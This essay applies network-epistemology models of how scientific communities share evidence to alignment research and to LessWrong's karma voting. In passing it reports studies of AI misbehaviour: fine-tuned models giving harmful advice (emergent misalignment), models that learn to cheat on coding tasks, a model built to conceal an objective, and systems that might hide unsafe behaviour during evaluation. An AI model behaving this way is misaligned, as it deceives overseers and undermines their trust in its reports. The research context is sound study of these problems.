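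*The kind of group you want to belong to* (Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, 2015) compared the accuracy of group judgements in a complete network and a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few reach across the group. The small-world network did better, and Zollman reports that in one experiment both the individuals and the group as a whole made smaller errors on it. He notes that this contradicts the standard model, in which people average their neighbours' opinions and the complete network should be among the best.

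The likely mechanism differs from Zollman's. When people hear one another's judgements, their errors become more alike and cancel less when the group pools its opinions. Participants in these experiments exchange opinions about a question but do not choose which method to test next, so the result is evidence that communication can reduce a group's accuracy, but provides little evidence about whether groups abandon good methods too early.

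Barkoczi and Galesic describe an experiment by Mason and Watts that compared eight networks and found that the fast ones performed better. Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations suggest this may be because the participants followed the most common solution, but they admit that they don't know exactly what the participants did. Zollman lists the same experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, which is hard to reconcile with Barkoczi and Galesic's description.

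*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports a larger experiment, in which 1,620 people could look for information, pass it on and write to each other freely. The paper argues that a well-connected core can help a group by limiting how much the people on the edge influence one another directly. Bala and Goyal's royal family was similarly central, but in that case the central position did harm.

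These experiments moderately support the general idea that slower or more clustered communication helps with hard problems, but they give much less support to the specific mechanism in Zollman's 2007 model. Zollman says that the network search experiments used landscape problems, and that many of the field's predictions about whole groups remain untested. Laboratory tasks are also short, and their participants have no careers or funding at stake and no commitment to a theory.

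### What the model can say about a real community

Rosenstock and colleagues distinguish two uses of a simple model. A "how-possibly" model shows that something can happen. For example, Brian Skyrms used models in which signals acquire conventional meanings through simple learning to answer the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had argued that words could not get their meanings by convention unless people already had language to agree on them. One working example was enough to answer Quine, even if its assumptions were unusual.

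A "how-potentially" model supports the stronger suggestion that something might be happening in real communities and is worth looking for. Rosenstock and colleagues put Zollman's work in this group. They think such a suggestion deserves serious attention if the effect survives changes to the model, or if there is good reason to think that a particular community meets the model's conditions. Zollman told them he sees his models in roughly the same way, although his 2007 paper concluded that when accuracy matters above all else "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals".

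Zollman's result refutes the claim that more communication always makes a group more likely to be right. It also shows what to look for in a real field: how close the rival approaches are, how much each round of work reveals, how many people test the doubtful options, and whether an abandoned approach keeps producing evidence. It does not establish how much accuracy a field would gain by cutting links, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured in real communities, and a change in how people explore can turn that gain into a loss.

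The result also changes if some members of the network are biased and try to persuade the community of their own view. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model of this by Holman and Bruner in which better-connected communities did better.

The finding that the Zollman effect occupies only a small part of the model's range is weaker than it sounds, because the size of that part depends on the range chosen. If Rosenstock and colleagues had stopped at a success rate of 0.51 instead of 0.7, it would look much larger. Real questions are also not spread evenly over the range. Researchers settle easy questions quickly and stop studying them, so a disproportionate number of the questions that stay open for years should be hard. However, a question can also stay open because nobody has a useful way to test it or because the tests share a flaw, and neither makes it hard in the model's sense. Deciding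 whether alignment research is in the hard regime therefore requires examining the specific questions it studies.

The idea that a period of diverse beliefs is useful has held up well in the robustness debate. Rosenstock and colleagues found it useful in every model they discussed, and Zollman now writes that its value depends critically on how difficult the problem is. The case for sparse communication as the way to produce that diversity is much weaker. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared it with changes in community size, the strength of initial beliefs, learning methods and weak ties between groups. Reducing the number of links was only one way to improve accuracy, and the improvements often required a lot of resources. Rosenstock and colleagues add that cutting links withholds data just when good data are scarce.

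## Whether alignment questions are hard in the sense the model requires

Alignment questions differ widely in how much evidence researchers can collect. A researcher who wants to know whether a change in training makes a chatbot lie less can count its lies before and after. Finding out whether interpretability will ever make AI systems safe may take many years, and people may still disagree about the answer. Nobody can yet safely run the experiment that would show whether an AI system more capable than its overseers does what they want.

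The argument for sparse communication requires alignment questions to be hard in the model's sense, meaning that rival approaches are nearly equally good, each round yields little data, and few people can test the approaches. It also requires that an approach, once abandoned, is not taken up again.

### Whether a training method lowers a measured failure

Researchers usually take a model with a known fault, apply a training method and compare how often the fault appears before and after. A second AI model scores the answers, so data are plentiful. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which studies training models to give consistent answers, draws on 509,453 scored responses from 95 evaluations. Nearly all of its 75 training runs lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and the direction of the change held in more than 96% of them wherever the researchers set the cut-off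 for a misaligned answer.

With this much data, chance variation in the answers can hide only very small differences. But a large number of answers can make a study seem more informative than it is, as attempts to replicate one well-known finding show.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. The new model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to use violence for quick cash. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

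Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences and had each model complete each one three times. A judge scored the resulting 720 answers per model from 0 to 10. They compared each model with a twin trained on secure code. They also trained every open model twice with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training.

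Emergent misalignment appeared again in GPT-4o, whose rate of misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds. Three showed it with only one seed, and seven with neither.

Sampling error cannot easily explain the GPT-4o result. With 720 answers from each of two models, the standard error of the difference between their rates is at most 2.6 points, so 13.4 points is about five standard errors. If the three completions of each sentence are so alike that they count as one, 13.4 points is still nearly three standard errors, and chance would hide a true difference of that size less than 0.2% of the time.

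Results also vary with the training seed, and collecting more answers does not reduce that variation. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment score of Llama-3.1-70B by 2.06 points with one seed and by 0.99 points with the other, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. The five models that showed the effect at least once did so in seven of their ten runs. If all five are susceptible, a team that trained each of them once would miss the effect in three cases out of ten on average. A trial in Zollman's model corresponds here to a training run, and many teams can afford only one or two. So some of these questions are closer to the hard regime than a million scored answers would suggest.

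In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, using a single seed for each of the 104 resulting models. They found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had found that larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models). Both results can be right, because the earlier correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion.

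Emergent misalignment also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein report that James Chua and colleagues found none in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Anyone who had tried only the code would have concluded that this model was immune. Researchers kept trying other data and models, which they could do easily because the models were open and the training method was public. An unlucky result probably won't end a line of research under those conditions.

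Access to the models limits who can do this. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks during the company's training also become misaligned in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. They had neither the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model, nor the details of the company's training. Their models often learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, trained identically except for the random seed, behaved badly 65% and 39% of the time on a test of whether they would frame a colleague. When a reader said another result seemed to conflict with Anthropic's, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error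 bars made it hard to say much.

It is therefore difficult to tell whether Anthropic's result depends on its models, its training or luck. Researchers can make this easier to tell by building public copies of private experiments. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that conceals an objective, so that others could test auditing methods on it. They based it on a model that four teams had investigated in an earlier exercise.

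Even so, most questions about a measured failure are outside the hard regime, because the differences are often large. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, they removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. A community that shares everything should notice an effect like that quickly, and sooner than a ring of researchers would.

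### Whether a research programme will pay off

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes steering a body of research as a fuzzy task. Unlike a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, a fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper classes steering research as "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement of the result is systematically flawed, because it involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

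Nobody knows how close the success rates of rival alignment programmes are. But a question can fall in the hard regime even if they aren't close, because in the measure of difficulty described earlier, a small amount of data has the same effect as a small difference. Suppose that projects in one programme succeed 70% of the time and projects in another 50%. After three projects, the better programme will still have more failures than successes 22% of the time. If its success rate is 60%, the figure is 35%. Alignment researchers may also have little data, because a project may take years, whereas a single batch in Zollman's simulations could contain a thousand trials.

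The field is also small, with roughly 600 technical researchers spread over dozens of agendas. If there were 40 agendas of equal size, each would have 15 researchers. Researchers switch agendas slowly, since someone who has spent years on interpretability can't move to agent foundations from one round to the next, as a simulated researcher would. This inertia protects diversity to some extent, whatever the communication network looks like.

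Most evidence about a programme comes from people who work on it, so an abandoned programme can stay abandoned, much as in the model. Interpretability might be a partial exception. Evaluators use probes, which read information from a network's internal state, to help judge whether a system is safe. They would probably keep testing probes even after most researchers had given up on fully explaining how networks work.

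The model also assumes that a method's success rate never changes. The systems that alignment researchers study change constantly, and a technique that failed on one generation might work on the next. Emergent misalignment shows how much results can depend on the system, since a team with access only to small models could reasonably have dismissed insecure code as a minor problem. These changes make it more harmful to abandon a programme too early, because the evidence against it goes out of date and nobody is left to notice. They also weaken the case for a ring, whose accuracy depends on slowly accumulating evidence about a fixed question.

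Among alignment questions, those about research programmes best match the model's hard regime. The match is weakest in how results are judged. The simulated researchers always agree on whether a trial succeeded, but alignment researchers can see the same interpretability result and disagree about whether it is progress. If they do, sharing more results may not bring the early agreement that sparse communication is supposed to prevent.

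### Whether alignment holds in systems more capable than their overseers

Researchers cannot put a very capable system in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues write that alignment solutions can currently be tested reliably only on models weaker than humans, where the risk is low and people can judge whether a technique has worked. Misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive, but a more capable system might show neither sign.

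Researchers therefore use alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for whether a system is aligned. Examples include honesty tests, probes, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Someone must then judge what a good score on the proxy implies about the system, and Bowkis and colleagues count this judgment as another hard-to-supervise task.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains why a good test score is weak evidence that a system is safe. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, but alignment researchers have to show that it will not do something, even under conditions that no test covered. This takes a lot of data even for an ordinary system. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4% after 720 answers with no failures, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes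 about three million trials with no failures. Navaie adds that an advanced system might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, in which case passing a test could itself be a sign of deception.

An alignment question that researchers have no way to test is too hard for the Zollman effect to appear. In Zollman's model, a ring helps because a researcher who keeps testing eventually gets better results and can pass them on. Without trials, researchers learn nothing in either a ring or a complete network. The measure of difficulty would still be 50%, a coin toss, which makes the question look like the hardest possible problem and so, misleadingly, the best case for sparse communication.

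| Feature | Lowering a measured failure | Backing a research programme | Aligning systems more capable than their overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between rivals | Often large | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data per round | Thousands of answers, but sometimes only one training run | Few results, open to dispute | No direct data, only proxies |
| Who can run the test | Many groups for open models, few for the largest and the private ones | A small number of specialists | Nobody, safely |
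| Cost of a test | Computing time | Years of skilled work | Possibly a catastrophe |
| Does an abandoned approach stay abandoned? | Rarely, since a new test is cheap | Quite possibly | No direct test could revive it |
| Fit with the hard regime | Poor, except where training runs are few | Good | Outside it |

### Random noise and errors that everyone shares

Noise affects each group separately, so one group's bad luck need not mislead another. A systematic error affects every group that uses the same flawed method. If the error of a single group's result consists of a shared bias *b* and random noise with variance σ², then the average result of *k* independent groups has an expected squared error of

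*b*² + σ²/*k*.

Adding groups reduces the second term and leaves the bias alone.

In the earlier example, a new method succeeds 51% of the time and the old one 50%. If the test misses some of the new method's successes and records a rate of 49%, a single batch of 1,000 trials favours the wrong method 74% of the time instead of 26%, and five pooled batches do so 92% of the time instead of 8%. More data then make the group more confident in the wrong answer, whatever its network. A group connected in a ring becomes confident more slowly, which might leave time for somebody to find the flaw, but the ring doesn't help anyone find it. Palmer's faulty search for stomach bacteria had the same problem.

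Research on emergent misalignment has several errors of this kind. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies still use the original scoring method, in which a judge rates each answer for alignment and coherence and the researchers apply fixed cut-offs. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for instance, uses the exact judge prompts of an earlier study. The measured rates change with the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. If a judge cannot distinguish nonsense from malice, every group that uses it will count some nonsense as malice. Golechha and colleagues had to correct the tests they took from Anthropic because the tests marked gibberish and confusion as misaligned. Another mistake is to count answers close to the training subject as evidence of broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026)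 reports that removing these answers reduces the measured rate by about a third.

Errors can also hide a problem. When Domingues and colleagues put the original eight questions to the models they had trained on insecure code, the average misalignment rate was zero. A larger test, which scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, showed that these models had become more discriminatory. The original questions were still useful as a rough measure, since their scores correlated strongly (0.84) with the overall change in behaviour across all 104 models. They were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed, and worst for deception.

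Checking for noise does not rule out systematic error. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* varied the cut-off for a misaligned answer but kept the original scores, all of which came from GPT-4o. That rules out an unlucky choice of cut-off, but if GPT-4o misjudges some type of answer, the same mistake will recur throughout the half a million scores. The gap between 20% and 6% in the first study of emergent misalignment is similar, because more answers to the same eight questions would only have measured the 20% more precisely.

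Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with combining many such studies into one judgement of whether a new AI system is safe. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the system is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and the theory is wrong, the risk is much higher, even though each paper may be sound on its own terms. As an invented example, if each paper has a 30% chance of being misleading and the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in 170,000. If they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the chance is at least one in ten.

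Their paper is mainly about research by AI agents, which may share more errors than people do because they have the same weights and training. But they also trace correlated errors to human reviewers' biases and to shared assumptions and methods, which exist in any research community. In most sciences, later experiments or everyday use eventually expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century in an ether that carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

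Using a variety of methods reduces a shared error, but cutting links between researchers does not reliably produce that variety. Groups that never speak can still download the same test. Here, the groups that built different tests did so because they had read the earlier work. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote new prompts because they knew what was wrong with the original eight, and Domingues and colleagues assembled their larger test from established benchmarks for much the same reason. The best case for isolation here is that a group with no access to the standard test might have had to invent its own, but its results would then be hard to compare with anyone else's. Domingues and colleagues hope that their test will become a shared standard, which would make studies comparable but would also spread whatever errors the new test contains.

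### Replication as an answer to noise

Replication is a more familiar remedy for noise than limiting communication. *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) argues that a repeat study with a nearly infinite sample would in theory uncover the truth, so any failure to replicate would come from chance in the original. In practice, many scientists could repeat a study and pool their results. The argument assumes a sound method, since a very large study with a biased test would still give a biased result.

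In Zollman's example of the four medical researchers, each result had a 40% chance of being misleading. The majority of 25 such results is misleading about 15% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%. The ring network helped by leaving D willing to run one more test. A rule that somebody must repeat every discouraging result would have had the same effect while letting everyone see all the data.

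The work on emergent misalignment supports this. Schreiber and Goldstein used a larger test and more models, and found that the danger of fine-tuning was narrower than it had looked. With insecure code, consistent misalignment occurred only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could avoid it by stopping training early while keeping at least 90% of the skill they were training for. They were building on a public finding, and hearing less about the original work seems unlikely to have helped them.

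This remedy depends on someone doing the replications. Replication, like exploration, is a public good, and it may well be rare. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common.

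That conclusion is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Navaie coded the papers alone, so nobody has checked the coding, and the confidence interval accounts only for chance in which ten papers were sampled. He presents the figures as indicative, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way. The marker itself is also a problem, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own central claim. The original report of emergent misalignment would probably score zero, although several groups have since tested the finding.

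AI agents might make replication easier, but *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes the practice as still at an early stage, and its agent failed to reproduce several results the researchers were confident in. Treating such failures as evidence against the original results would add noise.

Replication works best on questions about measured failures, where the case for sparse communication is weakest. It works less well for research programmes. Nobody can rerun ten years of interpretability research to see whether it would have gone better with different luck, and a second group working on the same programme at the same time is about the closest thing to a larger sample.

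## Sharing evidence and sharing conclusions: what forum votes transmit

In Zollman's model, linked researchers see each other's raw results, so each can calculate exactly how much those results should change her beliefs. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum may also contain results, but it usually comes with an argument, the author's verdict and a score based on readers' votes. Two people who read the same post may therefore share a lot of evidence or almost none.

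### What a reader can recover

People share evidence when they pass on results and data that others can weigh for themselves, and they share conclusions when they pass on only a verdict, a vote or a choice. Forum users do both, often on the same page.

| What a forum carries | What a reader can recover | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Results, with the method | Which way the evidence points, how strongly, and sometimes a flaw in the method | Results that nobody wrote up |
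| Arguments | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | How much evidence supports the premises |
| Verdicts, such as "this agenda won't work" | That the writer holds this view | Whether the view rests on the writer's own evidence or on someone else's opinion |
| Vote totals | That readers on balance approved or agreed | Who voted, why, and whether they checked anything |

An argument can share its author's evidence or only their conclusions. A reader can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a proof in agent foundations gives readers all the support its author has. An argument that interpretability will come too late to matter rests on forecasts, and a reader can understand it fully without learning how good the forecasts are.

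Verdicts also make it easy to count the same evidence several times. Suppose an experiment favours a claim by odds of 2 to 1, and five people read about it and say they believe the claim. Someone who starts at even odds and can see that all five rely on one experiment should end up at 2 to 1, or 67%. If she sees only the five verdicts and treats each as a separate finding, she doubles the odds five times and ends up at 32 to 1, or 97%.

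LessWrong's written norms favour sharing evidence. The LessWrong FAQ, first published in 2019, asks commenters to explain rather than persuade, and to give their own perspective instead of reporting the group's consensus or appealing to authorities. But the site also shows a score beside every post and comment, which summarises other people's conclusions.

### How sensible people can follow each other into a mistake

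Sharing conclusions can mislead a group even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal about which it is, and sees everyone's earlier choices but not their signals. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced flips a coin.

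Suppose people are deciding in turn whether to adopt a research method that is in fact good, and each person's signal is right two times in three. The first person follows her signal. The second can infer her signal from her choice. He makes the same choice if his own signal matches hers and flips a coin if it doesn't.

If the first two both adopt the method, the third adopts it whatever her own signal. The first adoption gives odds of 2 to 1 in the method's favour. The second multiplies those odds by only 1.25, to 2.5 to 1, because it might have come from a coin toss. If the third person's own signal is bad, it halves the odds to 1.25 to 1, which still favours adopting. Since she would adopt either way, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. Bikhchandani et al. call this an informational cascade.

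The chance that the first two both adopt the good method is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), or 5/9. The chance that both reject it is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they make different choices, which cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The group therefore ends up rejecting the good method with probability

(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7,

or about 29%. A cascade is also very likely to start early. The chance that none has begun after ten people is (2/9)⁵, about one in 1,850.

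| Who decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One person, on their own signal | 67% |
| Someone far down a long queue who sees only choices | 71% |
| Three people who pool their signals and take the majority | 74% |
| Fifteen people who pool their signals and take the majority | 91% |

Three people who share their evidence do better than a thousand who share only their decisions. People later in the queue have private signals too, but the others never learn what those signals were. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a later review by some of the same economists and Omer Tamuz, describes this as a complete blockage of learning.

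The blockage is easy to break among perfect reasoners, who know that a thousand identical choices may rest on two people's signals. The choices alone never make them more than 71% sure. If one person publishes a bad signal, the public odds in the method's favor fall from 2.5 to 1.25. The next person with a bad signal will then reject the method, and choices become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions can change suddenly. Real people are probably more stubborn, because they may mistake a thousand choices for a thousand pieces of evidence.

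Cascades also depend on how crudely people report their views. Starting from odds of 2.5 to 1 that the method is good, the third person would put the probability at 56% after a bad signal and 83% after a good one. She would adopt the method either way, so readers can't infer her signal from "I'm adopting it", but anyone who knew the set-up could work it out from her stated probability. A conclusion can therefore carry evidence if it is precise enough, though forum readers seldom know what the writer believed beforehand or had already read.

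The group in this model does better if it shares more evidence, with everyone publishing their signals, or fewer conclusions, with everyone choosing privately before seeing anyone else's choice. With fifteen people, either change gives a majority that is right 91% of the time.

In Zollman's model, by contrast, sharing more evidence can do harm, because researchers stop testing a method once they doubt it. In the cascade model each person gets a signal whatever the others think, so pooling signals cannot stop new ones from arriving. Simply reducing communication among alignment researchers would remove both evidence and conclusions. Zollman's result supports holding back some evidence, but only in the hard regime, whereas the cascade result supports holding back verdicts even when rival methods are not nearly equal. With signals that are right 90% of the time, the wrong cascade still happens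 in 6% of cases, while fifteen people who pooled such signals would almost never be wrong.

### Researchers who want to agree

People in a cascade follow others because they think the others know something. Some people also follow others because disagreeing openly is unpleasant or has bad consequences. In a famous experiment by Solomon Asch, people answering in public repeated their group's obviously wrong answer about 30% of the time.

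Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added this preference to the version of Zollman's model in which both methods are uncertain. Each researcher still estimates the success rates of two methods, A and B, and shares all results with her neighbours. But she now also gains a payoff *k* for each neighbour who used the same method in the last round, and loses *k* for each who used the other. If *a* neighbours used A and *b* used B, she chooses A whenever

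2*k*(*a* − *b*) > (estimated success rate of B) − (estimated success rate of A).

Suppose she puts A at 50% and B at 55%, and that six of her neighbours use A and three use B. If *k* is 0.01, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.05, so she works on A even though she believes B is better.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten on randomly generated networks, choosing between methods with success rates of 50% and 55%. With no conformity, 96% of the groups settled on the better method. At *k* = 0.1 only 55% did, little better than chance. This makes sense, because at that strength a majority of a single neighbour is worth 0.2, four times the real difference between the methods. With five methods and *k* = 0.5, groups found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as random choice would. Without conformity they found it more than 88% of the time.

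These researchers share every result with their neighbours and still go wrong, so sharing evidence does not prevent conformity. Sharing evidence may leave people with accurate beliefs that nobody else can see. At *k* = 1, everybody used the same method in 99% of runs, but in only about 16% of runs did everybody also believe in that method. An outsider who counted how many people worked on each agenda would infer a consensus that did not exist.

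Weatherall and O'Connor's historical example is Charles Maitland, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's doctor. In Turkey in the early eighteenth century, he had supervised her son's variolation, a deliberate mild infection that protects against smallpox. He knew it worked but was reluctant to perform it in front of other English doctors. The practice spread quickly among the nobility after Princess Caroline had her daughters variolated in 1722. Weatherall and O'Connor admit they cannot be sure conformity was the cause.

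Sparse networks also reduce the harm from conformity, but for a different reason. When *k* was very small, the networks that Weatherall and O'Connor compared gave similar results, though the complete network did slightly worse because of the Zollman effect. When *k* was 0.1, the ring did much better than the others. A researcher on a ring has only two neighbours. Where a good method is spreading, one neighbour uses it and the other does not, so the pressures to conform cancel and she goes by the evidence. In a complete network, everyone faces nearly the same majority.

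But the shape of the network matters as much as the number of links. Weatherall and O'Connor also simulated two tight groups with a single link between them. When conformity was strong enough, the groups settled permanently on different methods in 25% to 50% of runs. The person with the outside link learns which method is better, but she keeps using her own group's method, so her group never collects results on the other one.

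In other models, conformity can help. Zollman found in 2010 that when each person starts with one fairly reliable piece of private evidence and then adopts the majority view among their neighbours, the group often becomes more accurate, because a majority vote pools independent information. Weatherall and O'Connor reply that the researchers in their model have no reliable starting information. That fits a new idea that many people initially doubt. In a model by Mohseni and Williams, which Weatherall and O'Connor also describe, people state opinions instead of sharing evidence, and listeners allow for the chance that a speaker is just conforming. Everyone eventually reaches the truth. In the short run, people connected in a ring are more likely to say what they think, while opinions are least informative when everyone is linked to one central person.

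How far this applies to alignment researchers depends on *k*, which the model takes as given. Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity does less damage when the better method is much better, so it should matter most when the methods are nearly equal. They also cite experiments in which people conformed less when the task was important and correct answers earned money. On hard tasks, the same conditions made people conform more, presumably because those who were unsure relied on others. High stakes might therefore make alignment researchers more likely to follow each other on the questions they find hardest.

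### How karma weighs votes and orders posts

LessWrong's FAQ asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Upvotes are therefore meant to direct attention, not to indicate what is true. The site's page *Vote strength* gives the scale by which users with more karma get heavier votes.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote (click and hold) |
|---|---|---|
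| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Two strong votes from users with 25,000 karma add as much to a post's score as strong votes from twenty newcomers. Readers can hover over the score to see how many people voted, but not who they were. The FAQ's justification is that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new arrivals. One user recalls that the weighting was also partly meant to keep large influxes of newcomers from overwhelming the site's culture.

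If voters judge independently, the best way to combine their yes-or-no verdicts is to weight each by ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the chance that the voter is right. A voter who is right 55% of the time gets a weight of 0.2, and one who is right 88% of the time gets about 2. So giving experienced users ten times the weight is reasonable if they are that much better judges. But karma comes from other users, who vote for what they want to see more of. A writer can collect it by being accurate, or by being clear, entertaining or agreeable to people who already have a lot of it.

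Votes also determine what people read. LessWrong ranks recent posts with a formula from Hacker News that balances score against age, so high-scoring posts stay near the top for longer. Moderators also choose about three posts a week to feature. The mailing list for featured posts had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half opened the email. Non-members' submissions to the Alignment Forum are already public on LessWrong while they wait for review, and the forum's administrators consider the reaction there when reviewing them.

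A commenter on the FAQ explained how this rewards being early. Most people read only the top few comments, so an early comment collects more votes because more people see it. For example, a comment that 600 people read and 5% upvote scores 30, while a later one that 100 people read and 10% upvote scores 10, although its readers were twice as likely to upvote it. The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, uses the same software as LessWrong. Lizka and Ben, who work on the forum, describe a similar loop there. Sorting by karma hides irrelevant posts, but posts with high karma stay visible for longer and so gain more karma. Lizka and Ben considered renaming the list of "Top" posts to make it clearer what karma measures.

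### Separating agreement from approval

With only one kind of vote, a score of 30 could mean that readers learned something from a comment or that they already agreed with it. Writers could earn karma by repeating popular opinions and lose it by arguing well for unpopular ones. In mid-2022, LessWrong began letting readers cast separate approval and agreement votes on comments. The agreement vote affects neither the writer's karma nor the order of the comments.

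Someone who sees a comment with 30 karma and −10 agreement can now tell that readers found it worth reading but mostly rejected its conclusion. This helps a field that needs to preserve minority approaches, because it protects writers who defend them. It works only if voters judge the two questions separately, and some LessWrong users expected that most would not.

The new agreement score is a purer form of conclusion sharing than karma, since it tells readers what earlier readers believed but none of their reasons. Lauren Maria complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Lauren Maria's Shortform*, that it lets people disagree without saying why. *Overall karma vs agreement karma* points out that agreement votes are weighted too, so a higher total need not mean that more people agree. The total can even be positive when most voters disagree. If two users with 1,000 karma strongly agree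 with a comment and nine newcomers disagree, the comment shows +3.

### What one early vote does

It is hard to tell from a comment's final score whether people voted for its quality or followed earlier votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, separated the two with a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site. They randomly altered the starting ratings of some comments and left others alone for comparison. Aral told MIT News that the site, which he could not name, worked much like Reddit.

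A false positive rating raised the chance of further positive ratings by 32% and the final rating by 25% on average. False negative ratings did not have the reverse effect, because later users tended to correct them. The herding also depended on the topic. Taylor's own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends partly on the order in which people happened to vote.

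This is good causal evidence because the comments that got the head start were chosen at random, but it is more than a decade old and comes from a general news site. A LessWrong post, *Meta*, brought the finding to users' attention, although its writer had come to like karma after seeing how well people there used it. Readers who know about the bias may resist it better, but LessWrong gives some posts a much larger head start than the experiment did. According to a comment on *Vote strength*, a new post begins with its author's own strong upvote, so a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10 and a newcomer's starts at 1.

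The same commenter described reading posts months late, finding the order of the comments "more or less fine", and so seeing little point in voting strongly. A late reader like this leaves the early voters' ranking in place. This does no harm if the ranking is right, but if it is wrong, later readers cannot tell from the score that anyone abstained.

### A filter for attention, and its limits as review

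The best defence of karma is that nobody can read everything. Popular posts on the Effective Altruism Forum attract dozens or hundreds of comments, and one user, replying to Lauren Maria, argued that it helps when the best-liked comments rise to the top, despite the risk of groupthink. Without a filter, readers would choose posts by title or author, and important results might reach almost nobody. The models leave out this problem, since simulated researchers take in all their neighbours' results without spending any time on it.

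Votes also do less damage than the choices in a cascade, because a forum shows the evidence next to the score. People in the 1992 model never see one another's signals, but a LessWrong reader who doubts a popular post can read its argument, check its data and write a reply. A few early voters can still start something like a cascade if readers use scores to decide what to think. Readers who use scores only to decide what to read judge the evidence for themselves, but they all judge the same evidence. The forum then works like Zollman's complete network for the few popular results, while results with low scores reach hardly anyone.

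*Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that weighting votes by karma makes groupthink worse, because a fairly small number of people can decide which threads everyone sees. The usual reply is that the weights grow slowly: on LessWrong's scale, twenty times as much karma raises a strong vote only from 10 to 16. Slow growth limits the influence of any single voter, but it does less to limit the combined influence of a few dozen experienced users with similar tastes, whose votes arrive early and all count for nine or more.

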